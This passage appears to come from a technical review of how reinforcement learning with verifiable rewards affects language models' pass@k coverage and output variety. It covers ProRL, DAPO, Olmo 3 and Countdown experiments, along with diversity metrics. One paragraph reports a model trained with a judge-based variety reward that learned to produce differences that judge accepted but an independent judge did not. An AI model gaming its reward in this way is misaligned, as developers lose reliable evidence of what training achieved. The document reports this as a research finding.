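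In percentage terms, most of these models were more likely to gain an unsolved question than to lose a solved one. Losses still outnumber gains because the starting checkpoints had already solved most of the questions, so far more could be lost than gained. A harder test set, with more unsolved questions, might show a different balance. The table therefore doesn't rule out ProRL's argument, particularly since it omits the Reasoning Gym puzzles. Even within the table, version 2 of ProRL made 39 of its 48 gains outside mathematics.

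Some losses may matter less than others. Version 1 lost 163 questions, including 26 from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, on which it gained only three. The earlier checkpoint had 2,048 attempts at each question, so it may have got some of these names and dates right only by guessing.

To look for losses without relying on sampled successes, Wu and colleagues measured how likely ProRL and its starting checkpoint were to write the exact solutions that two stronger models had written. On the AIME 2024 questions that ProRL had lost, the geometric mean probability of a token in the solutions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 59% to 47%, which makes a 100-token passage billions of times less likely. The probability rose on competition problems that ProRL had gained. But it also fell on questions that neither ProRL nor its starting checkpoint could solve, so part of the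 drop may be a general move away from the stronger models' style.

### Supervised and reinforcement training on the same data

The models in the table differ in starting checkpoint, data and training method. Wu and colleagues therefore trained two versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same data set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. They trained one by SFT on example solutions and the other by DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens and skips questions on which the model's answers are all right or all wrong.

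With 256 attempts per question, SFT gained 97 questions and lost 46 across five of the six benchmarks, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. On the sixth, the 30 problems of AIME 2024, SFT gained as many as it lost and DAPO gained one more than it lost. A user who asks only once would often prefer the DAPO model. On Minerva, for example, DAPO solved 41% of the problems at the first attempt and SFT solved 36%. But further sampling helped DAPO little after eight attempts, and by 256 attempts it had solved 55%, compared with 67% for SFT.

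So the base model and the problems do not by themselves make a loss of coverage inevitable. However, the two methods give the model different information. SFT trains it on complete solutions, some of which may use steps it would rarely generate, while DAPO only marks its own attempts right or wrong.

Wu and colleagues also followed a DAPO run on a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint for 300 steps. On 675 olympiad problems, the number lost relative to the start grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained shrank from 13 to 5. Coverage at 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. This matches the late losses that Yue and colleagues saw. Wu and colleagues also report that coverage on AIME 2025 and Minerva rose temporarily before it fell, but the rise peaked at one question on each benchmark, which could easily be chance.

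### Which crossovers hold up

Yang re-examined the pass@k curves behind the dispute, using the confidence bands described in the previous section. The nine public models in this audit included four of the SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. On a new pool of 1,000 problems, the estimated curves of all four crossed those of their base models, at between 25 and 74 attempts. Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model narrowly passed the test mentioned earlier, and it no longer passed after correction, so none of the nine has an established crossover at standard token limits.

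This makes the published curves weaker evidence that those models lost solutions, but they may still have lost some. The three Qwen models in the group were behind by 1.7 to 2.5 points at 128 attempts, close to the losses Yang later confirmed in other models with a cleaner test. Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any overlap with one of the main training sets, and allowed 32,000 tokens per answer.

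| Model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Lost / gained at 128 attempts | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 | 33 / 12 | supported |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 33 / 11 | supported |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 14 / 22 | none |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 22 / 21 | not supported |

Both 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts. The data did not show a loss for either 7-billion-parameter model. This difference may come from the starting checkpoints rather than model size, because the two smaller models share one checkpoint and the two larger models share another.

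The result for Skywork-OR1-7B seems to conflict with the earlier count, in which the model lost 34 mathematics questions and gained two. But that count used 8,192 attempts per question and Yang used 128, and questions that take thousands of attempts to solve hardly affect a comparison at 128. Unfinished answers may also contribute. In Yang's test, Skywork ran out of tokens in 7.6% of its answers, compared with 2.8% for its starting checkpoint, and both studies used about the same token limit.

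### Equally hard questions, opposite results

Two questions that are equally hard before RLVR can change in opposite directions, so RLVR does not, as a general rule, make easy questions easier and hard questions harder. In Yang's data, the checkpoint from which ProRL was trained solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The split is not a sampling accident, since it appears in both halves of the answers. ProRL solved the first problem in 53 of 64 attempts in one half and 52 of 64 in the other, and never solved the second problem in either half.

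Such unequal effects can lower pass@k even while average accuracy improves. Suppose a base model solves each of two questions in 1% of attempts, and training raises the success rate to 7% on the first question but cuts it to 0.01% on the second.

| | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Each question before training | 1% | 92.4% |
| First question after training | 7% | almost 100% |
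| Second question after training | 0.01% | 2.5% |
| Average after training | 3.5% | 51% |

Accuracy per attempt has more than tripled, but the chance of success within 256 attempts has dropped from 92% to 51%. If both questions had risen to 3.5%, the model would have solved both almost every time within 256 attempts. Success on the first question was already close to certain at 256 attempts, so it could rise only slightly, while success on the second could fall almost to zero. For any k above 1, spreading the success probabilities out around the same average lowers the average pass@k. The same curvature biases the shortcut formula for pass@k.

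Pass@256 can fall even if training makes the model much worse on only a small share of questions and better on the rest. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each question in a large set in one attempt. If training lowers that chance to 0.01% on 8% of the questions and raises it to 7% on the rest, pass@256 goes down.

To measure how much this matters, Yang fitted a statistical model to the results and gave all equally hard questions the same average improvement. ProRL's crossover disappeared, and DeepScaleR's moved from 23 attempts to 51. This suggests that training helped on average on most hard questions, and that the loss came mainly from how much its effect varied among equally hard ones.

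The questions that collapsed made up about 3% of the 1,060 for each of the two smaller models, and Yang reports that leaving them out removes the crossover. At 128 attempts this is bound to happen, because the collapsed questions are by definition the ones the trained model lost, so only gains remain without them. In a more informative control, Yang removed the same number of the hardest questions that the earlier checkpoint had solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results, and both curves still crossed.

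Some apparent collapses will be due to chance. The starting checkpoint solved 27 of the problems exactly once in 128 attempts. ProRL never solved 44% of these, and DeepScaleR never solved 59%. But a problem whose success probability stayed at 1 in 128 would go unsolved in 128 new attempts 37% of the time, so ProRL's figure is barely above what chance would produce.

Better evidence comes from an earlier ProRL test with a limit of 16,000 tokens, in which the model lost 22 questions. Yang kept sampling, and 13 of them still had no correct answer after 4,352 attempts. In that test, the most common wrong answer to a lost question made up 88% of the model's output on average. At the 32,000-token limit, the share was 51% to 58%, compared with 32% for similarly hard questions that the models could still solve. In about half the cases, the repeated answer was also the starting checkpoint's most common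 wrong answer.

For example, one olympiad problem requires the solver to allow for overlapping regions to get the correct answer, 179/250. The trained model's written reasoning identified the overlap, but then expressed doubt and returned to the simpler calculation, which gives 89/125. The model gave this wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts.

### Controlled runs up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training method, so Yang trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates on a pool of 8,000 problems, with different group sizes and KL penalties. The fifth used SFT on the 1,405 problems in that pool that had reference solutions.

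Yang tested all the models on 3,000 new problems, sampling 256 answers to each problem from every model and then 4,096 fresh answers to each of the 700 hardest. GRPO raised the score at one attempt much more than SFT did, by 23 points in one version compared with 12 for SFT. But all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they were still behind by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The SFT version stayed ahead of the base model throughout and led by 24 problems at the end.

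The evidence that SFT outperforms the base model is stronger than the evidence that GRPO underperforms it. At 4,096 attempts, the confidence band for SFT lay entirely above zero, while the bands for all four GRPO versions included zero. Only the GRPO version with groups of eight had a supported crossover, at fewer than 4,096 attempts. The four GRPO curves are similar, but they aren't independent confirmations because Yang compared each with the same base-model answers to the same problems. The runs also had 17 to 30 times fewer steps than DeepScaleR or ProRL, so they can't show whether longer training would recover the lost problems or lose more of them.

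These findings agree with the comparison of SFT and DAPO at 7 billion parameters. In both studies, reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, while supervised training solved more questions over many attempts. Both studies used mathematics questions and started from closely related Qwen models, so the pattern may not hold as well for other subjects or models.

### A trillion-parameter run

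In the largest public test so far, Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) applied RLVR directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active for any one token. During early training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while first-attempt accuracy kept climbing.

Tang and colleagues conclude that RLVR works in two phases, in which the model first discovers new ways of reasoning and then learns to use them more consistently. On this view, both sides of the dispute are partly right, and a study's result depends on when in training it measures the model. The flat curve also differs from the decline that Yue and colleagues saw in a 7-billion-parameter model. The difference may come from scale or from the training recipe, which included a KL penalty and raised the maximum answer length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

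Some of the early rise could come from learning to write complete, readable answers rather than from new reasoning, because the base model rarely wrote out its steps and the reward required a particular answer format. Yang found that this effect can be strong in a small Qwen base model that failed to finish 78% of its answers. Its trained versions outperformed it at every number of attempts tested. The plateau is also ambiguous, because pass@1024 could stay steady if the model lost the ability to solve as many questions as it gained. Tang and colleagues did not publish question-by-question counts or confidence bands.

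### From small models to frontier systems

The best-supported claim is that RLVR on mathematics can leave a small model unable to solve a few per cent of the questions its starting checkpoint could solve, even though the trained model is much more accurate at the first attempt. The loss tends to grow with further training on a narrow set of problems, and is concentrated in questions where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. The stronger claim that a trained model can never go beyond its base model does not fit ProRL's lasting lead on three kinds of puzzle.

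These results don't establish a limit for the leading commercial systems. The tests need the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, which the companies don't release, so outsiders can't count what the finished models have lost or gained. The companies may also combine training methods that these experiments study separately. Tang and colleagues, for example, ran reinforcement learning, used the resulting model to write shorter solutions, fine-tuned the original base model on those solutions and then ran reinforcement learning again. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% after the first round to 92.5% after the second. They still describe the knowledge acquired in pretraining as a rigid upper bound, but none of their experiments tests that claim.

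These studies also use tasks in which a model writes an answer and a checker marks it. Systems that run code, look things up and revise their work receive new information along the way, so they could reach solutions that the base model would almost never write in one go. Yue and colleagues name training on this kind of multi-step work as a possible way past the limits they observed, and Yang lists tool use among the settings where it is still unsettled whether crossovers occur.

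## Measuring variety and separating lost errors from lost valid answers

Pass@k shows whether a model can still solve a question, but not whether it still has several ways of solving it. It also doesn't apply to stories or advice, which no automatic check can mark right or wrong. To measure variety, researchers sample several outputs for each prompt and score how much they differ. The common scores measure different kinds of variety, so one can rise while another falls after the same training. Most also fall when a model stops making mistakes, even if it loses no valid answers.

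### What the common scores measure

*Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams* (EAD) measures variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n successive tokens. If a batch contains T n-grams in total, of which U are different, and the model's vocabulary has V tokens, then

EAD = U / (V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^T))

The denominator is the number of different items that T random draws from the vocabulary would produce. It corrects for length, because longer texts repeat themselves more. With a vocabulary of 100,000, 1,000 draws produce about 995 different items, but 100,000 draws produce only about 63,200. Karouzos and colleagues average the score over n from 1 to 5. EAD pools the whole batch, so repeated phrases lower the score whether they occur within one story or across several. The score rises when two texts make the same point in different words.

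*Embedding distance* is meant to ignore wording. An embedding model turns each output into a vector (a list of numbers), with similar content giving vectors that point in similar directions. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged over all pairs in the batch. It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 1 if the outputs have nothing in common. It can miss small differences that matter. For example, an embedding model may place "The court acquitted the driver" and "The court convicted the driver" close together because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

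*Contradiction scores* suit that case better. For each pair of outputs, a classifier estimates the probability that the first implies the second and the probability that the first contradicts the second. We subtract the probability of contradiction from that of implication and average over both directions. The batch's score is 1 minus the mean over all pairs. It is 0 if all outputs imply one another, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions predominate. A high score can reflect a range of views or incoherence. Karouzos and colleagues also match sentences by position, so two outputs that make the same points in a different order can look unrelated.

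The *Vendi score* estimates how many effectively different outputs a batch contains. We put the similarities between all K outputs into a K-by-K table, divide every entry by K, and find the eigenvalues λ of the result. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Suppose a model produces four outputs, A, A, B and B, where A and B have nothing in common. The similarity table has ones within each identical pair and zeros elsewhere. After division by 4, its eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. Their entropy is ln 2, so the Vendi score is 2. Four identical outputs would score 1, and four unrelated ones would score 4. Karouzos and colleagues compute the Vendi score from the same embeddings as their distance score, so agreement between the two scores is not independent confirmation.

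These scores are poor at detecting the loss of a rare answer. If 15 of 16 outputs are identical and the last is unrelated to them, the Vendi score is 1.26 and the average embedding distance is 0.125. If the unrelated output disappears, the scores fall to 1 and 0. In a batch where the other outputs also vary, noise would hide a change this small. If an evaluator knows the valid solutions to a problem, counting how often each one appears works better.

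### Uncertain words, settled answers

Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and 0.69 for a fair coin toss. *Token entropy* is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over all positions in the sampled answers. *Answer entropy* is the entropy of the final answers, where p is the fraction of samples that give each answer.

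Token entropy and answer entropy can be very different. If a model chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every step of a 100-token solution but always reaches the same result, its average token entropy is 0.69 nats and its answer entropy is 0. If it is certain of 99 tokens and chooses between two equally likely options at the other, and those options lead to different results, its average token entropy is 0.007 nats and its answer entropy is 0.69 nats.

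Wu and colleagues found this kind of split when they drew 32 answers to each question on five mathematics benchmarks. Average token entropy rose from 0.44 in ProRL's starting checkpoint to 0.52 in ProRL, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, equivalent to a drop from about 3.7 to 1.9 equally common answers. In DAPO-32B, another model trained with RLVR, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Both measures fell in the AceReason and Skywork models.

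Developers who watch only token entropy during training could therefore believe that a model is still exploring when its answers have already converged. But the fall in answer entropy isn't evidence of harm, because the measure includes wrong answers. ProRL's accuracy on these benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. If a question has one right answer, a model that always answers correctly has an answer entropy of zero, however many methods it uses.

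### Scoring the correct outputs separately

We distinguish lost errors from lost valid answers by scoring the variety of all outputs, then removing the wrong ones and scoring the variety of the rest. Suppose a programming task has two valid designs, A and B. A simple variety score is the chance that two randomly drawn programs are of different kinds.

| | Before training | After run 1 | After run 2 |
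|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| Design B | 20% | 50% | 4% |
| Wrong programs | 60%, six kinds at 10% each | none | 60%, six kinds at 10% each |
| Variety of all outputs | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Variety of correct outputs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Run 1 cuts total variety by about 40%, but the model still uses the two designs equally often, so the variety of correct outputs does not change. Run 2 hardly affects total variety because the errors are as varied as before, but design B has almost disappeared. An analyst who saw only total variety would worry about run 1, even though the loss of valid answers happened in run 2.

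Variety among correct outputs can be measured only on questions with at least two correct outputs, so a weak model's score comes mostly from the questions it finds easy. Comparing models only on questions where both have enough correct outputs removes this bias. Averaging over pairs of correct outputs instead of counting distinct correct answers also helps, because a model with more correct answers has more chances to produce a new kind.

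### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues traced variety through 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, covering three lines of training from the same base model. The Think line began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from Think's SFT checkpoint and trained on about 2.2 million further examples, which came from a wider range of sources and had no worked reasoning. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

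The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, fiction and questions about contested values. The researchers removed the Think models' written reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only final answers. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, averaged over all tasks, in percentage points of the base model's level.

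| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss came in SFT, while Instruct lost much more in DPO than Think did. Instruct's SFT began from a checkpoint that had already lost 62 points, so its 38-point loss reflects a partial recovery. On the median task, the broader examples restored about 40% of what Think's SFT had removed. Further supervised training can therefore widen a model's outputs as well as narrow them. The two lines differ in both data and starting checkpoint, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed.

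RL-Zero's variety came with much lower reliability. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models were right on the first attempt 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge model rated RL-Zero's stories about equal to the base model's, but it preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons.

The scores disagreed sharply on those stories. From the base model to the final Think model, embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models express much the same content in varied wording. Part of the rise in EAD might also come from less repetition within each story.

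On PRISM, a collection of prompts on contested values, the final Think and Instruct models had almost the same embedding distance, about 0.09, but Think had a contradiction score of 1.04 and Instruct had 0.95. Think's answers contradicted one another more often than they agreed, but the researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different views or inconsistency.

They also tested whether Think's reasoning before it answers reduces the variety of its outputs. They inserted an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer immediately, and concluded that this did not restore variety on any task. Most of their measurements support this conclusion. On GSM8K, for example, embedding distance went from 0.051 to 0.052.

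The three summarisation tasks are an exception. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the judge preferred these summaries to the reference versions only 13% of the time, down from 38%. The restored variety may therefore be mostly bad summaries, and there was no automatic check to filter them out.

### How much of the narrowing remains among correct answers

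For the six tasks with an automatic check, Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in embedding distance among correct outputs with the fall among all outputs.

| Task | Narrowing that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Three mathematics benchmarks | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

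By this measure, HumanEval outputs became more alike almost entirely because the wrong programs disappeared, while most of the narrowing on IFEval affected valid responses. The MBPP figure is doubtful. Between the base model and the final Think model, embedding distance fell from 0.291 to 0.089 among all MBPP outputs and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones. From these scores, the share of the narrowing that remains among correct outputs is 65%, and from the Instruct scores it is 62%.

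A comparison of program structure also suggests real narrowing on MBPP. The researchers broke each correct program's syntax tree into small pieces and measured how many pieces two programs did not share. This distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the final Think model on MBPP, but only from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval.

These percentages are not true shares, because total variety is not a sum that includes the variety of correct outputs. In the example with designs A and B, run 2 lowers the variety of correct outputs by 0.32 and total variety by 0.05, which gives a "share" of more than 600%. The percentages are useful for ranking tasks, but the two scores they are calculated from are more informative.

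Variety also affects *majority voting*, in which a system samples several answers and returns the most common one. With 16 answers to each GSM8K question, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the final Think model's by only 0.4 points. Think had at most seven points to gain, so it is fairer to compare models with equal accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct solutions were about twice as varied, and 7 for Think without its reasoning.

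Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to that variety among correct solutions. But all correct solutions give the same final answer, so the spread of wrong answers affects the vote more directly. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. The right answer usually wins the vote if the errors divide equally among six wrong answers, but usually loses if the errors all give the same one. Voting can therefore help a model less when its errors become more alike, even if its correct solutions stay as varied as before. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered the accuracy of every model.

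On HumanEval, where tests can check every program, the final Think model solved more problems at the first attempt (87.7% against 81.2% for the final Instruct model), but Instruct solved more within 16 attempts (98.2% against 95.7%).

These results come from one model family at one size. The researchers sampled every model at the same temperature, although the developers recommend a higher one for the base model. At the recommended settings, the base model's average embedding distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the trained models' loss of variety would look slightly larger. The study scored only final answers, so it can't show whether the Think models still reason in different ways before giving similar answers.

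### Is the narrowing mostly quality control?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training removes little useful information. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is, and on controversial yes-or-no questions. On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between five sampled answers was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, but the chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long.

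To find information that the base model gave and the chat model left out, Lake and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate how fully a chat answer covered each base-model answer, and how helpful the base-model answer was. The base-model answers with much information missing from the chat answers were mostly unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the base model usually argued for yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. The researchers call this a move from *distributional pluralism*, where different samples express different views, to *Overton pluralism*, where one answer includes several. A score that only compares answers with one another will fall after this change, even though a person who asks once sees more viewpoints than before.

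This is good evidence that a fall in variety can be harmless when one answer can include the alternatives. It doesn't carry over to a story, which can have only one opening, or to a program, which can have only one design. The evidence also relies on GPT-4's judgement of what is helpful. If GPT-4 underrates an unusual perspective, losing that perspective will look like removing unhelpful content.

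Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue differently, by counting the distinct valid outputs a user gets from a given number of samples. Suppose a base model writes 20 working programs in 100 attempts, all different, and a trained model writes 90, consisting of 45 different programs that each appear twice. The trained model's working programs are less varied because half are repeats, but the user gets 45 distinct ones instead of 20.

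The researchers tested this on 108 programming prompts that specified the input but left the program's purpose open. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test input. In models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, preference training and reinforcement learning made the valid programs less varied but increased their number enough to raise the combined measure. On 100 story prompts, where a language model judged both quality and similarity, the preference-trained models also scored higher on this measure.

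One version of their score for programs averages over all pairs of outputs and counts a working and a failing program as different, so failures can raise the score. A model that writes the same working program half the time and fails the other half scores about 0.5, while one that writes that program every time scores 0. Counting distinct valid programs avoids this problem. But a model with a higher count may still have lost valid programs, since the 45 programs in the example need not include any of the base model's 20.

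Removing errors can't explain a loss of variety when all the alternatives are equally good. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for a random number between 1 and 10. All ten numbers are valid, but GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time, and a Llama 2 chat model put more than 60% of its probability on 5.

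Hu and colleagues propose comparing a model's outputs with the distribution they should follow. For random numbers, the prompt specifies that distribution, but for stories or opinions, the evaluator has to choose a reference, such as human writers or survey respondents. The studies they review found that leading models produce fewer distinct outputs than human writers and a narrower range of factual claims than a web search. On some survey questions about politics and morality, models gave nearly the same answer every time. A gap between models and people doesn't show that post-training caused it, but one of the studies compared training stages and found that variety fell with each one.

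How much a loss matters therefore depends on what the user wants to vary. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) start from *functional diversity*, meaning differences that a user would find meaningful. They sort tasks into eight categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference, and include tasks whose answers should be alike. A question with one correct answer should get that answer every time. For a mathematics problem, the result should stay fixed but the method may vary. In fiction, the plot and characters may vary. Averaging one variety score over all three would mix wanted differences with unwanted ones.

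### When variety is only on the surface

People's judgements of similarity do not closely follow embedding scores. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate 90 pairs of responses, first for overall similarity and then for meaning and form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, gave 0.61. For form, the correlation was only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance. The raters' judgements of form followed visible features, above all whether both responses used lists. They rated one pair 2 out of 5 for overall similarity, although its embedding similarity was 0.85.

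Different measures can show opposite trends. Qiu and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026, on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Embedding distance between different models fell by 10%, which suggests that models are converging. But distance by sentence matching rose by 9.6%, and models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly.

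Within each model, the results were more consistent. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly, 17 showed a model's responses to the same prompt becoming more alike. These trends span releases that also differed in size and architecture, so they can't be attributed to post-training alone. They do show why an evaluator should report repetition within a model separately from similarity between models. Switching models helps a user avoid repetition only if the other model gives different responses.

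*The One-Word Census* (2026) attributes disagreements between variety scores to the mixing of form and content. It avoids this ambiguity by comparing 105 models on one-word answers, which either match exactly or do not. The method works only for questions that one word can answer.

To measure variety in longer texts, researchers must decide which features matter. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction by language models, criticises earlier work for measuring repeated words and embedding distances without specifying which properties of a story are worth preserving. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines two such properties, a story's emotional arc and its type of opening. Variety in both collapsed even in models trained with methods designed to preserve it. Developers usually test these methods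 with word-based or embedding scores, which measure neither property directly.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found a similar problem in mathematics. They asked people whether two correct solutions used the same approach, meaning the same mathematical tools, set-up and point of view. Word-based and embedding scores often disagreed with these judgements. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as restated conditions, which can hide a difference in method. Conversely, when the researchers changed only local wording or notation, such as by writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, solutions with the same approach scored as further apart than solutions with different approaches.

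They then used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, while two human annotators agreed on 80%. Existing scores usually separated sets with one approach from sets with two, but were much less reliable at separating two from three, or three from four.

Lee and colleagues used this judge to count the approaches in 16 correct solutions to each of 150 problems. A base model with 3 billion parameters averaged 2.30 approaches per problem. With ordinary GRPO training, the average fell to 1.79. With a version of DIVER, a training method that rewards varied text, it fell to 1.52, even though the text became more varied during much of the training. About 81% of that increase in variety came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

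Replacing the text score with a judge did not solve this. Lee and colleagues rewarded the model when a second judge, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, placed its solutions in different groups. The number of approaches still fell, from 2.03 to 1.66 according to that judge and from 2.30 to 1.43 according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. The drop measured by GPT-5.2 was larger than under ordinary GRPO. The model had learned to produce differences that the Qwen judge accepted but GPT-5.2 did not. Once developers use a variety score as a training reward, it is no longer reliable evidence of variety, so they need a different score to test the result.

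## Testing whether a missing behaviour is deleted or no longer started

Pass@k and variety scores can show that a model has stopped producing a solution, but not whether it has lost the ability to complete that solution or just no longer starts it. To find out, researchers supply the beginning of the missing behaviour and let the model continue, or retrain the model briefly and measure how fast the behaviour returns.

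### Access times execution

Suppose a problem has several routes to a correct answer, and call one of them b. The chance that a sampled answer solves the problem by this route is

P(solve by b) = P(start b) × P(finish correctly, given that b was started)

The first factor is *access* and the second is *execution*. Suppose a model starts a route in 20% of its answers and finishes it half the time, so 10% of its answers solve the problem this way. After training, only 1% do. Access may have fallen to 2% while execution stayed at 50%, or execution may have fallen to 5% while access stayed at 20%. If we write the opening of the route into the model's answer and let the model continue, it will succeed 50% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. Once access is close to zero, this is the only way to measure execution, because the model hardly ever starts the route on its own.

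Zhou and Li ran this test on Countdown, the number game described earlier, because a program can list every valid solution. Each problem gives three or four numbers, and a solution must use each exactly once. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 open with "4 ×", so they belong to the same route. The 150 test problems had 379 routes, or about two and a half per problem.

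The researchers followed two 3-billion-parameter models through RLVR. They trained one themselves with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. For the other, they used a public series of checkpoints trained with GRPO. Solution coverage is the share of all valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples per problem.

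| Checkpoint | Correct at one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The PPO comparison starts at step 50 because the base model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a readable format. (The paper's text describes a more than fiftyfold rise in accuracy between steps 50 and 275. The table shows a rise of 5.6 times, and the larger figure fits a start at step 25.)

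On the 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%, so the overall drop did not come only from problems the model stopped solving. The model solved another 33 problems only at step 50, and none only at step 275.

### Supplying the opening

Zhou and Li then chose up to two routes per problem and wrote the opening of each route into the model's answer. The table gives the share of continuations that reached a valid solution by the chosen route.

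| Text supplied | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opening | 0.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| First number and operator | 11.3% | 21.2% | 13.1% | 18.8% |
| Whole first calculation | 10.2% | 27.6% | 14.3% | 22.5% |

The paper emphasises the rise from 1.8% to 21.2% at step 275, but some rise is almost guaranteed, because a model given an opening only has to finish the route rather than find it as well. The test prompt also seems to have lowered the PPO model's success rate. With no opening supplied, only 6.0% of its answers were valid by any route, compared with 28.5% in ordinary use.

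The 21.2% success rate after the supplied opening is well above chance, since on average only 7.0% of the possible ways to complete the arithmetic reach the target. It is also higher than the 11.3% at step 50. Across 359 routes tested at both steps, completion rose by 10.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 14.3). Training therefore made the model better at finishing these routes, while making it less likely to start many of them.

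In the GRPO results, an opening raised the late checkpoint's use of the chosen route from 10.4% to 18.8% but lowered its rate of valid answers by any route from 43.4% to 35.4%. The model still does better on the routes it usually takes.

An opening must not give away the rest of the solution. Zhou and Li had a solver write the openings because prefixes cut from the model's own successful reasoning already contained the plan. When given those prefixes, cut just after the first operator of the final answer, the late PPO checkpoint finished correctly 99.9% of the time. In a version of the test where the model retried after a failed attempt, giving it only the first number produced a completion rate of 1.5%, the same as a plain invitation to retry, while giving it a completed calculation produced 21.1%.

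The researchers also compared, without sampling, the probabilities that the PPO model gave to 1,530 prepared solutions at steps 25 and 275. Each token up to the first operator became about 90 times less likely on average (a geometric mean), while each later token became only about 1.3 times less likely. The contrast is smaller over whole segments because the opening has about two tokens and the rest has about eleven. The opening became about 4,900 times less likely and the rest about 21 times. The drop in the rest doesn't necessarily mean worse execution, since the model can finish the same route in other words or with a different calculation.

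### How far the ability survives

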